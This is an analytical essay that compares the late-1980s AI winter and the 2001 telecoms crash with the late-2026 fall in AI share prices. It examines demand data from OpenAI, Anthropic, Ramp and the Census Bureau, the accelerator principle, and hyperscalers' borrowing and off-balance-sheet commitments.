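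### The Pentagon's retreat, from late 1987

Fear of Japanese competition had brought American public money back into AI. In 1981 the Japanese government, with companies and universities, began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI practical by 1992. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national programme in response, warning that the United States would lose computing as it had lost television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale military use as soon as computers improved. They chose self-driving vehicles as a test.

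Work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Its leaders then moved computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical calculation. Figures for the cuts are hard to find. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history with no named author, puts DARPA's funding for expert systems at $3 million in 1989–90, and for AI and robotics together at less than $31 million. It also reports that Strategic Computing disappeared from the budget in 1993. These amounts are plausible but need better evidence.

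The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with research prototypes rather than commercial products. Phillips cites authors who blame excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research centre in Japan, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm. The project ended too late to have caused the collapse in the American market. It had more effect on the boom, because fear of it led the United States, Britain and Europe to spend more.

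### Which came first?

Judging by the dates, private buyers retreated before DARPA did. Symbolics was losing money by the autumn of 1986, and Lisp Machines Inc. was bankrupt by April 1987. DARPA cancelled its autonomous land vehicle at the end of that year, and its funding for expert systems was still falling two years later. Some suppliers kept their military customers longer. Carnegie Group did not lose its defence business, which made up 40 per cent of its revenue, until 1992.

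However, many private orders depended on public money. Researchers working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, bought many of Symbolics' machines. Graylin and colleagues link part of the company's decline to the end of that programme, but the programme continued until 1993, so it could explain lower sales in 1987 only if it had changed what it bought. Chuck Williams, a co-founder of Inference, told Phillips that many AI firms got into trouble early that year as the government lost interest in their projects. Williams also thought that military sponsorship had created an artificial market for tools. Inference had weaker links to the leading laboratories and won fewer government contracts, so it had to find corporate customers early, which later helped it survive.

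The government's share of the market is uncertain. A newspaper article carrying Newquist's remarks in late 1987 claimed that AI was too expensive for almost anyone except the military and the federal government. Two years later, Cutter Information Corp. estimated that government, including defence, accounted for 24 per cent of expert-system use, behind manufacturing at 34 per cent. That estimate came from a small sample, and expert systems had become cheaper in the meantime. Commercial competition probably started the fall in Lisp machine sales, and weaker government demand probably deepened it and made it harder for suppliers to recover. DARPA had its own disappointing projects and a shrinking budget, and the dates don't support the idea that angry corporate customers persuaded the Pentagon to withdraw, as Roger Schank had feared in 1984.

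The computer scientist James Hendler argued in 2008 that government cuts to basic research preceded the collapse by about a decade. In his account, governments made these cuts in the 1970s, and companies spent the 1980s developing the results of earlier research. By the end of the 1980s, he argued, no new ideas were ready to fix the weaknesses of expert systems, such as their tendency to fail on cases that the rules didn't cover. Phillips also dates a decline in DARPA's AI funding to the late 1970s, which is consistent with Hendler's account. But his argument is hard to test, because the field kept growing through that decade and DARPA spent heavily again from 1983. The cuts could help explain why expert systems stayed so difficult to maintain, but they do much less to explain why people bought Sun workstations instead of Lisp machines.

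### Thirteen years of decline

Attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999, but the decline probably overstates the damage to research. The big conferences of the mid-1980s had come to resemble trade shows, and many of the people who stopped coming may have been salespeople and their customers. The field also lost prestige. No one won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

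Some of the technology sold better once companies stopped calling it AI. Programmers used rules for what they now called business logic and to protect computer networks. Former Stanford students founded Trilogy in 1990. It sold software that did for other companies' sales departments roughly what XCON had done for DEC. A former employee of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory founded i2 Technologies, which planned production for manufacturers. Its 1998 revenue was $362 million, more than three times Cutter Information Corp.'s estimate of what all American expert-system tool vendors had earned in 1989, including consulting. Both companies concentrated on particular business problems, whereas the first start-ups had sold general-purpose tools.

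Researchers also had more freedom to try other methods, as Haigh shows in a later Communications of the ACM column. In 1988 Judea Pearl published an influential book on reasoning with probabilities, a method that let programs update the probability of a statement as evidence arrived instead of treating it as true or false. At IBM, a group that didn't call its work AI had been training speech-recognition programs on large collections of text, and by about 1992 similar statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language. Dragon was selling usable dictation software for home computers by the end of the 1990s.

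The main AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed neural networks, but they slowly returned. In 1986, the year conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training networks with several layers. Hinton soon moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on Star Wars. By 1996 the manufacturer NCR was selling machines that used a neural network from Bell Labs to read the amounts on cheques. The winter cut off money for the methods that had been fashionable, while the work that led to today's AI continued in telephone and computer companies, in engineering and psychology departments, and in Canada.

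The winter was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American companies were closing their AI groups. Haigh suspects that historians have missed other exceptions because most English-language histories of AI cover little beyond the United States and Britain.

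## Has demand for AI fallen along with AI share prices since October 2026?

AI share prices have fallen much further than demand for AI. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost half its market value between 6 October and 20 November 2026 and had recovered little of it by early December. That autumn, Nvidia's sales set a record, more American firms reported using AI, and customers ran more work through AI models. But customers are spending barely more than in the summer. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat through October and November, and spending on AI models by a large sample of American businesses has hardly grown since July.

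### The fall in share prices

Nvidia's shares peaked at $243.37 on 6 October. In mid-October, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, slumped after a chart of its rising borrowing costs spread on social media. Other AI shares fell with them (Investing News Network, 2026).

The next large drop came on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which American voters backed limits on data centres. By midday the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 5.2 per cent and chip shares were heading for their worst day since March 2020, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*.

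Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. Five days later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Analysts had expected about $108.9 billion, and the shares at first rose by about 4 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. On 19 November Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, in the largest stock market listing ever. They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next day.

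The market's low point so far was on 20 November, when Nvidia fell 14 per cent, to 47.5 per cent below its 6 October level. Over the same six weeks, the Nasdaq lost 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, lost 11.6 per cent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that Nvidia's board had ruled out Huang's return, but the board reversed that decision on 23 November. The shares then had their biggest one-day gain in 23 years, worth nearly $1 trillion. They had lost about half of that gain by the morning of 25 November, judging by the prices in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. On 4 December, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia and its rivals Broadcom and AMD each fell by about 8 per cent (closing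 figures from The Brussels Times, 2026). That left Nvidia about 43 per cent below its October high. Anthropic has done much better, with its shares 45 per cent above their listing price on 3 December.

### Why did shares fall?

Analysts have blamed the fall in share prices on higher interest rates, the vote against data centres, Nvidia's troubles and doubts that spending on AI will pay off. All of these probably contributed, but the timing and pattern of the losses fit some explanations better than others.

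The Federal Reserve was raising rates while AI shares were falling, and the American government was paying about 5 per cent to borrow for ten years. High rates make distant profits less valuable today, which hurts AI companies more than most. Krishna Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI told International Business Times that the Fed was not the main cause of AI's troubles, but that their timing was no coincidence. That seems right, since Nvidia fell four times as far as the S&P 500, a large gap for interest rates alone to explain. On 4 December the ten-year rate dropped from 5.09 to 5.01 per cent, partly because investors were moving money from technology shares into government bonds, so rising rates can't have caused that day's selling.

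The election is a good explanation for the fall in share prices on 5 November. The chipmakers Micron and AMD each lost about 14 per cent, while Microsoft lost 2.8 per cent and Meta 3.4 per cent. However, Nvidia had already been falling for a month, and shares had risen the day after the vote. Limits on data centres also restrict the supply of computing power rather than customers' demand for it.

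Huang's return is a rough test of how much Nvidia's own troubles mattered. It restored nearly $1 trillion of the more than $2.5 trillion that the company had lost, but half of that gain lasted only two days. The Securities and Exchange Commission is still investigating Nvidia's accounting, so his return did not end the company's problems. But those problems don't explain why AMD's shares fell so sharply on 5 November, a week before Huang resigned.

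Doubts about returns fit the timing of more of the falls in AI shares than other explanations do. AI shares fell in early October when investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion they had assumed. They fell again on 4 December over OpenAI's revenue. Between those falls, investors kept selling despite Nvidia's record sales, which makes sense if they doubted that Nvidia's customers would earn enough to keep buying.

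Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, thinks the crash reflects doubts about how companies are financing AI rather than about the technology. Investing News Network similarly thinks that rising costs worried investors more than weak demand did. The two worries are hard to separate, because a company that borrows at a higher rate needs more revenue to repay its lenders, so disappointing revenue does more damage than it would have when interest rates were low.

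### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Revenue had grown much faster in the third quarter. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue rose by more than 70 per cent in those three months, which implies an increase of some $20 billion from about $29 billion at the end of June.

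The Journal's sources put much of the blame on a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Gupta reports in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for the model at launch. The error may have held down the November figure, though OpenAI has not disclosed by how much.

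Annualised revenue has confused investors because OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently. OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains how this difference led to the shock in October. Investors had used Anthropic's method to estimate OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion in August, and when OpenAI announced 70 per cent growth, they added it to that estimate. The missing $20 billion came from their overestimate rather than from lost business.

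OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, OpenAI would take in 43 per cent more than in 2026 but less than half of its forecast for the year. Flat sales were enough to ruin expert-system companies in the late 1980s.

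Anthropic's actual revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and the half-year total in Anthropic's original prospectus. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, which is still faster than most companies grow.

However, most of that growth seems to have come early in the third quarter. At the end of July, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $65 billion. If that was July's revenue multiplied by twelve, July brought in about $5.4 billion, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion a month for August and September, only about 7 per cent more. This calculation is rough because Anthropic may have based its figure on the last weeks of July, when revenue was probably higher than at the start of the month.

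Anthropic doesn't appear to have been short of customers. It spent $5 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). It would have had little reason to do this if it had capacity to spare. Some of its revenue may not last, though, because other developers buy Claude's output to train their own models, and Anthropic is trying to limit this.

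The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth largely to stronger competition, including from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right about competition, some of the slowdown reflects customers changing suppliers. Switching can't explain all of it, because spending on both companies has been growing slowly since the summer.

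### More use at lower prices

The most detailed evidence on spending comes from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks what tens of thousands of American businesses pay for AI. Developers charge many of these businesses by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Token spending on Ramp rose by 42 per cent in July, then by 1.5 per cent across August and September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent in October while the average price of a token fell by 21 per cent. These figures imply that businesses used nearly 30 per cent more tokens in October than in September for almost the same amount of money.

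Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks falling prices are the main reason spending has stalled. The price firms paid per token fell by 41 per cent between March and September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Kharazian rules out a seasonal dip because token use kept rising through August and September.

Many investors had expected lower prices to increase total spending, citing the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. For spending to rise, a price cut of 21 per cent has to increase use by more than 27 per cent. In October use increased by only slightly more than that.

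Price cuts did increase total spending for a time. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found that token use on Ramp had multiplied by 11.1 while spending multiplied by 4.7, so customers were paying far less per token but far more in total. The more recent stall also appears at OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports that spending there is levelling off and that further price cuts produce less and less extra use. Kedrosky notes that OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, although its users include many of the developers keenest to try new models.

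Estimates of growth for the whole year are much higher. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the total a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Its estimate is still compatible with Ramp's data, because spending can grow very fast early in the year, almost stop growing by the end, and still be far above the previous year's total.

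Ramp also looked for signs that AI agents were working unsupervised. Such agents could run all week and use far more tokens than people do. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card transactions. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Total use grew so much over the year that Sunday use probably grew too, but more slowly than use on working days. Even so, unsupervised agents have not yet produced the extra demand that some investors expected.

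### A few customers, mostly buying code

One per cent of the businesses on Ramp account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most are venture-backed technology, finance or technical-services companies. In October the typical firm in this group spent about $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm on Ramp.

Anthropic's own revenue is less concentrated, but the top 1 per cent of its customers provided 46 per cent of it in August, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, according to an estimate by the research company YipitData quoted in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Anthropic has nonetheless become a little less dependent on individual buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that two customers generated nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, whereas the top five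 provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, and none exceeded 10 per cent. It now has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, compared with about 950 a year earlier.

These customers can cut back quickly. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which customers can reduce without cancelling anything. Businesses told Kharazian that long contracts rarely commit them to unusually high spending and often come with discounts. Many of the biggest spenders also rely on investors' money, so a long fall in share prices could make it harder for them to raise more, which could reduce AI revenue.

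These businesses buy AI mostly for programming. Engineering departments made up 72 per cent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they spent less than in the summer. Customer service offset some of the decline, rising from 0.8 per cent of spending in June to 13.3 per cent in October, probably because companies are using AI models to answer customers' questions. Kharazian doubts that customer service alone can bring OpenAI and Anthropic large gains, since companies can do that work with cheaper models.

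The decline in engineering spending is the closest these figures come to an absolute fall in demand. It matters because engineering is by far the largest market, but the decline has lasted only a few months, and engineers' use of AI rose over the same period.

### Users and firms

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. Many pay nothing, but the company has started to earn money from them by selling advertisements in ChatGPT. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said advertising reached an annualised rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday. That rate was based on a single day's sales during the busiest shopping season, and Friar expected it to take a while to become steady.

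The US Census Bureau's business survey is a better guide to how many firms use AI, because it is nationally representative. According to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3 per cent of American firms with employees had used AI in the two weeks to 16 November 2025. By 4 October 2026 the figure was 24.6 per cent, and by 1 November 25.0 per cent. It rose fairly steadily, with no sign of a drop when share prices began to fall.

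Following an executive order, the last two surveys asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", which the bureau explains was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first result under the new wording was 24.2 per cent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

This survey has been misleading before. In late 2025 it appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, and *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an article republished in Mint, called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. It later broadened the question to any part of the business, so the old and new figures aren't comparable. But under the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 41 per cent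 in October. The apparent decline in 2025 is a good reason not to infer too much from two flat months at OpenAI.

Firms' use of AI has also kept up with their plans. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and 21.7 per cent were using it by the end of June.

Other estimates of adoption are much higher. In October 56.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used it regularly. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that these sources measure different groups and different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states, based on Ramp's data, that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, but Ramp's customers are not typical, and the Census Bureau's figure of about a quarter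 is a safer estimate for the country as a whole. Growth on Ramp has slowed to about one percentage point a month or less, and Kharazian suspects that the market is near "the top of the S-curve", with few new customers left to win.

Most firms that use AI spend little on it. Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had completed its training programme and found that 86 per cent used AI in 2026, up from 77 per cent a year earlier. Yet 73 per cent used only free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). AI developers could lose many such customers without losing much revenue, but budget cuts by a few hundred large technology companies could do far more damage.

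### Chips and cloud services

Demand for chips is still growing fast. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier and 20 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment, up 71 per cent in a year, while smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other buyers spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before.

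These sales are a poor guide to demand since the crash, because the quarter ended before the November rout and customers order such equipment well in advance. Nvidia has also helped some customers pay. It had $109.7 billion invested in other companies at the end of the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), and some of those companies buy its chips.

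Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, 12 per cent more than in the last. Because the current quarter is a week longer, revenue per week would rise by only about 4 per cent. That would be much slower growth than in the previous quarter, though the company may well do better than its forecast, as it has just beaten analysts' expectations by 6 per cent.

The hyperscalers' cloud businesses were still growing when they reported results in late October, according to Investing News Network. Part of that growth depends on orders from OpenAI and Anthropic.

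### Which kinds of demand have fallen?

| Kind of demand | Latest change | Data run to | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' demand for AI shares | Nvidia about 43% below its October high | 4 December | Fallen |
| Engineering departments' spending (Ramp) | Below its summer peak | October | Fallen |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Flat over two months | End of November | Stalled |
| All AI spending by businesses (Ramp) | Up 1.65% in a month | October | Slowed |
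| Anthropic's revenue | Up 47% in a quarter, after 144% | End of September | Slowed |
| Share of US firms using AI | 25.0%, from 17.3% a year earlier | 1 November | Growing |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | Up 21% in a quarter | 25 October | Growing |

Investors are still funding AI companies but have become more selective. Anthropic raised $81 billion the day before the market's low point, while OpenAI had to cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and accept a lower valuation.

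None of the other changes is a collapse in demand, because businesses' total spending on AI is still rising slightly. But apart from share prices, only OpenAI's revenue figure covers any time after 20 November, so most of these measures would not yet show whether customers responded to the crash by cutting their AI budgets. And as NDTV Profit noted after the selling on 4 December, one company's revenue doesn't establish what is happening across the industry.

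The biggest mismatch is between chip sales and the revenue of the companies that use the chips. At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year, roughly what Nvidia takes in every three months. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because hyperscalers also use Nvidia's chips for their own products and other customers. But between August and October, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 23 per cent, while AI spending by the businesses Ramp tracks grew about 3 per cent.

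## How could slower growth in demand become a collapse in investment?

Companies buy much of their computing equipment to handle growth, so their orders can fall sharply when growth slows, even if people still use AI more each year. The telecoms industry had a slump like this in 2001 and 2002, when internet traffic was still doubling every year. The AI industry has some of the same weaknesses, including large debts, suppliers that finance their customers, and contracts that depend on forecasts of very fast growth. But its biggest buyers are far richer than the telecoms carriers were and could pay for most of their plans without borrowing. An investment bust is therefore more likely to start with OpenAI and the companies that borrow to supply it than with Amazon or Microsoft.

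### The accelerator principle

The economist John Maurice Clark noticed in 1917 that railways' orders for new cars followed the growth of traffic rather than its level. Economists now call this the accelerator principle. A company orders equipment either to expand or to replace what wears out. If K is the equipment it already has, g is the growth in capacity it needs this year, and d is the share it retires each year, then:

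orders = (g + d) × K

Suppose cloud companies own 100 units of computing equipment and retire 20 per cent of it each year. If use grows by 60 per cent in a year, they need 60 extra units and 20 replacements, so they order 80. If use grows by only 20 per cent, they need 20 extra units and 20 replacements, so they order 40, half as many, even though use is still growing.

This example compares two possible versions of the same year, but a real slowdown comes after a boom, which leaves more equipment to replace. After a year of 60 per cent growth, the companies own 160 units. If growth then slows to 20 per cent, they order 64 units, 32 to expand and 32 to replace old ones. That is a fifth less than the year before, and half the 128 units a chipmaker would have prepared for if it expected the boom to continue. If growth stayed at 20 per cent, orders would pass their old peak within two years,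 so slower growth alone produces a dip rather than a collapse.

Overbuilding makes the fall in orders much worse. Suppose the companies order 80 units because they expect use to grow by 60 per cent, but it grows by only 20 per cent. They now own 160 units and need 120. The next year they retire 32, which leaves 128. Use grows by another 20 per cent, so they need 144 and order only 16.

| What happens | Orders in year one | Orders in year two | Change |
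|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows 60% in both years | 80 | 128 | +60% |
| Growth slows from 60% to 20% | 80 | 64 | −20% |
| Growth stops after a year at 60% | 80 | 32 | −60% |
| Buyers expect 60% in year one, but use grows 20% in both years | 80 | 16 | −80% |

It is hard to say how close AI chip orders are to falling. Nvidia's sales have been doubling each year. If the stock of AI chips has been doubling too, and owners retire a fifth of it annually, orders will fall once required capacity grows by less than 40 per cent a year. In October, AI spending by businesses on Ramp rose at an annualised rate of about 22 per cent, but their token use rose by nearly 30 per cent in that month alone.

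The right figure to compare with 40 per cent depends on why tokens are getting cheaper. If developers are using less compute per token, the need for compute may be growing little faster than spending. If they are accepting lower profits to win customers, the need for compute is growing about as fast as token use, and chip orders are safe for now. Both are probably happening. For example, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If all of that came from using less compute, people would have to use Muse more than ten times as much before Meta needed more compute to run it. Developers also use a lot of compute to train new models, and the amount depends more on their plans and funding than on how much people use current models.

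### Backlogs, old chips and debt

A supplier with a long backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts can maintain its sales for a while after new orders fall. Shortages also help sustain sales because they leave some demand unmet. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft evidently wanted more equipment than it could get.

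Suppliers can also overestimate demand during a shortage, because customers who fear a long wait may order from several suppliers and cancel whatever they don't need. Cisco, the largest maker of internet routers, struggled to meet demand in 2000. In 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of stock that it no longer expected to sell.

Replacement orders also limit the fall in investment, because AI equipment doesn't last long. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, puts the useful life of servers and related equipment at three to five years, while Google generally assumes six. But owners who are short of money can run old chips for longer. In the example where growth slows from 60 to 20 per cent, if the companies retired nothing that year, orders would fall to 32 instead of 64.

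The short useful life of chips does make a glut end sooner. In the overbuilding example, orders recover from 16 units to about 58 in the third year because much of the surplus has worn out. Telecoms carriers had to wait much longer, since fibre lasts for decades. For lenders, however, chips are worse collateral than fibre. Whoever bought a bankrupt carrier's network could wait for traffic to grow, but a chip that sits idle for three years may be worth very little.

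Debt makes a slump worse because interest and rent stay the same when revenue falls. A company that paid for its data centres out of profits can leave some of them half empty, but one that borrowed may have to rent out its spare computers for whatever it can get. That drives down rental prices and gives other companies less reason to buy new equipment. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* argues that the industry's real test is whether it can survive if spending merely stops accelerating, because its creditors have lent against forecasts that assume acceleration.

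### The telecoms crash

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new carriers rushed to build networks. Many planned for growth that did not exist. Executives at WorldCom, which owned the internet carrier UUNET, claimed for years that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would be more than twelvefold growth in a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report.

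Traffic had briefly grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs collected what data they could for *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and found that traffic was by then roughly doubling each year. By Odlyzko's later estimates, traffic on the main American networks rose from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000, an increase of 13 to 23 times. Doubling every hundred days would have multiplied it by about 25,000. The claim persisted partly because carriers kept their own figures private, and nobody published reliable totals after the government stopped running the internet's main network in 1995.

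Telecom carriers put roughly $500 billion into networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times. Some of that money came from their equipment suppliers, which lent to or invested in carriers so that they could buy the suppliers' products. This practice, called vendor financing, was especially common at Lucent and Nortel, the largest North American makers of telephone equipment. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. Nortel had about $3 billion in customer financing.

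Vendor financing increases a supplier's sales in good years but also increases its losses in bad ones. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier that connected offices to the internet by radio. Winstar spent the loans largely on Lucent's equipment and services, and Lucent recorded the purchases as revenue. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million, so Lucent lost loan money as well as a customer.

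Only a low single-digit percentage of the fibre in the United States was in use by 2001. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part, so carriers sensibly laid spare strands while it was open. But new equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so carriers needed fewer strands than they had planned. Cheaper ways of running AI models could leave data centres empty for the same reason.

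Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July, after it admitted to a huge accounting fraud, was the largest in American history at the time. Lucent's sales fell from about $29 billion in its 2000 financial year to about $12 billion in 2002, and Nortel's fell by around two-thirds, even though internet traffic quadrupled over those two years by Odlyzko's estimates.

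Traffic was still doubling every year, so slower growth in traffic can't explain the crash. Carriers had built for much faster growth, and investors stopped lending when they realised this. The telecoms crash is therefore closest to the last row of the table above, where buyers have overbuilt. Demand eventually caught up, as Croucher notes, citing research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, but many of the companies that built the networks did not survive to benefit.

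Most of the new telecoms fibre was idle, whereas AI developers in 2026 have been paying high prices for scarce computing capacity. That difference is reassuring, but much of the capacity that companies have ordered won't be available until 2027 or later, so today's shortage is weak evidence that they will need all of it.

### Spending more than they earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, including about $220 billion by Amazon. They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend as much as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

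Even a trillion dollars would be only about 37 per cent more than this year's total. So even if the four companies keep to their plans, suppliers' sales to them would grow much more slowly than they have recently. A supplier that expands its factories expecting another 84 per cent increase could be left with a lot of unused capacity.

Until recently these companies paid for their data centres with their own profits and had plenty of money left over. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

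In the latest quarter, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more cash than it generated, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. It was Meta's first quarterly shortfall since it listed its shares in 2012. Of the four companies, only Microsoft had cash left over, about $18.6 billion. Alphabet's shortfall looks a little larger than its AI spending alone would explain, because it also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for computer systems it plans to sell.

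SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has the most aggressive plans. It expects to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mainly in data centres in Tennessee. It would have to raise much of the extra money from investors, so it is more likely than Microsoft to cut its plans if markets stay weak.

### Borrowing on and off the balance sheet

Hyperscalers sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. Other totals for 2026 vary because they cover different companies and kinds of bonds, but borrowing is clearly rising. Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion in 2027.

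Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. In the simplest arrangement, a landlord borrows money to build a data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler. Accounting rules don't require the hyperscaler to record a debt until the lease begins. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-centre rent at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet started, more than all the debt Moody's attributed to the five companies.

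Meta and the private lender Blue Owl Capital set up a separate company that raised $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana. Meta rents the site on fairly short leases, which suits equipment that ages quickly, but the company's lenders want protection in case Meta leaves early. Meta has therefore guaranteed the site a minimum value and would have to make up any shortfall. The guarantee could cost Meta up to $28 billion, yet it records no liability for it. According to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025), hyperscalers are increasingly using such structures to avoid looking overexposed.

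The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion by the middle of 2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. This is much larger than the Moody's figure, probably because it includes promises to buy chips, energy and other supplies as well as leases. Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September. Such promises differ from debt because the buyer gets something for its money, but a company that has signed them can't cut its spending as quickly as its annual plans suggest.

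The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that AI companies' share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" while their debts are growing. It also warns that many of the loans will last longer than the chips they pay for. A borrower could still owe money on equipment it has already thrown away. According to Realtid, lenders have begun to charge hyperscalers more than other companies with the same credit rating, especially for long loans.

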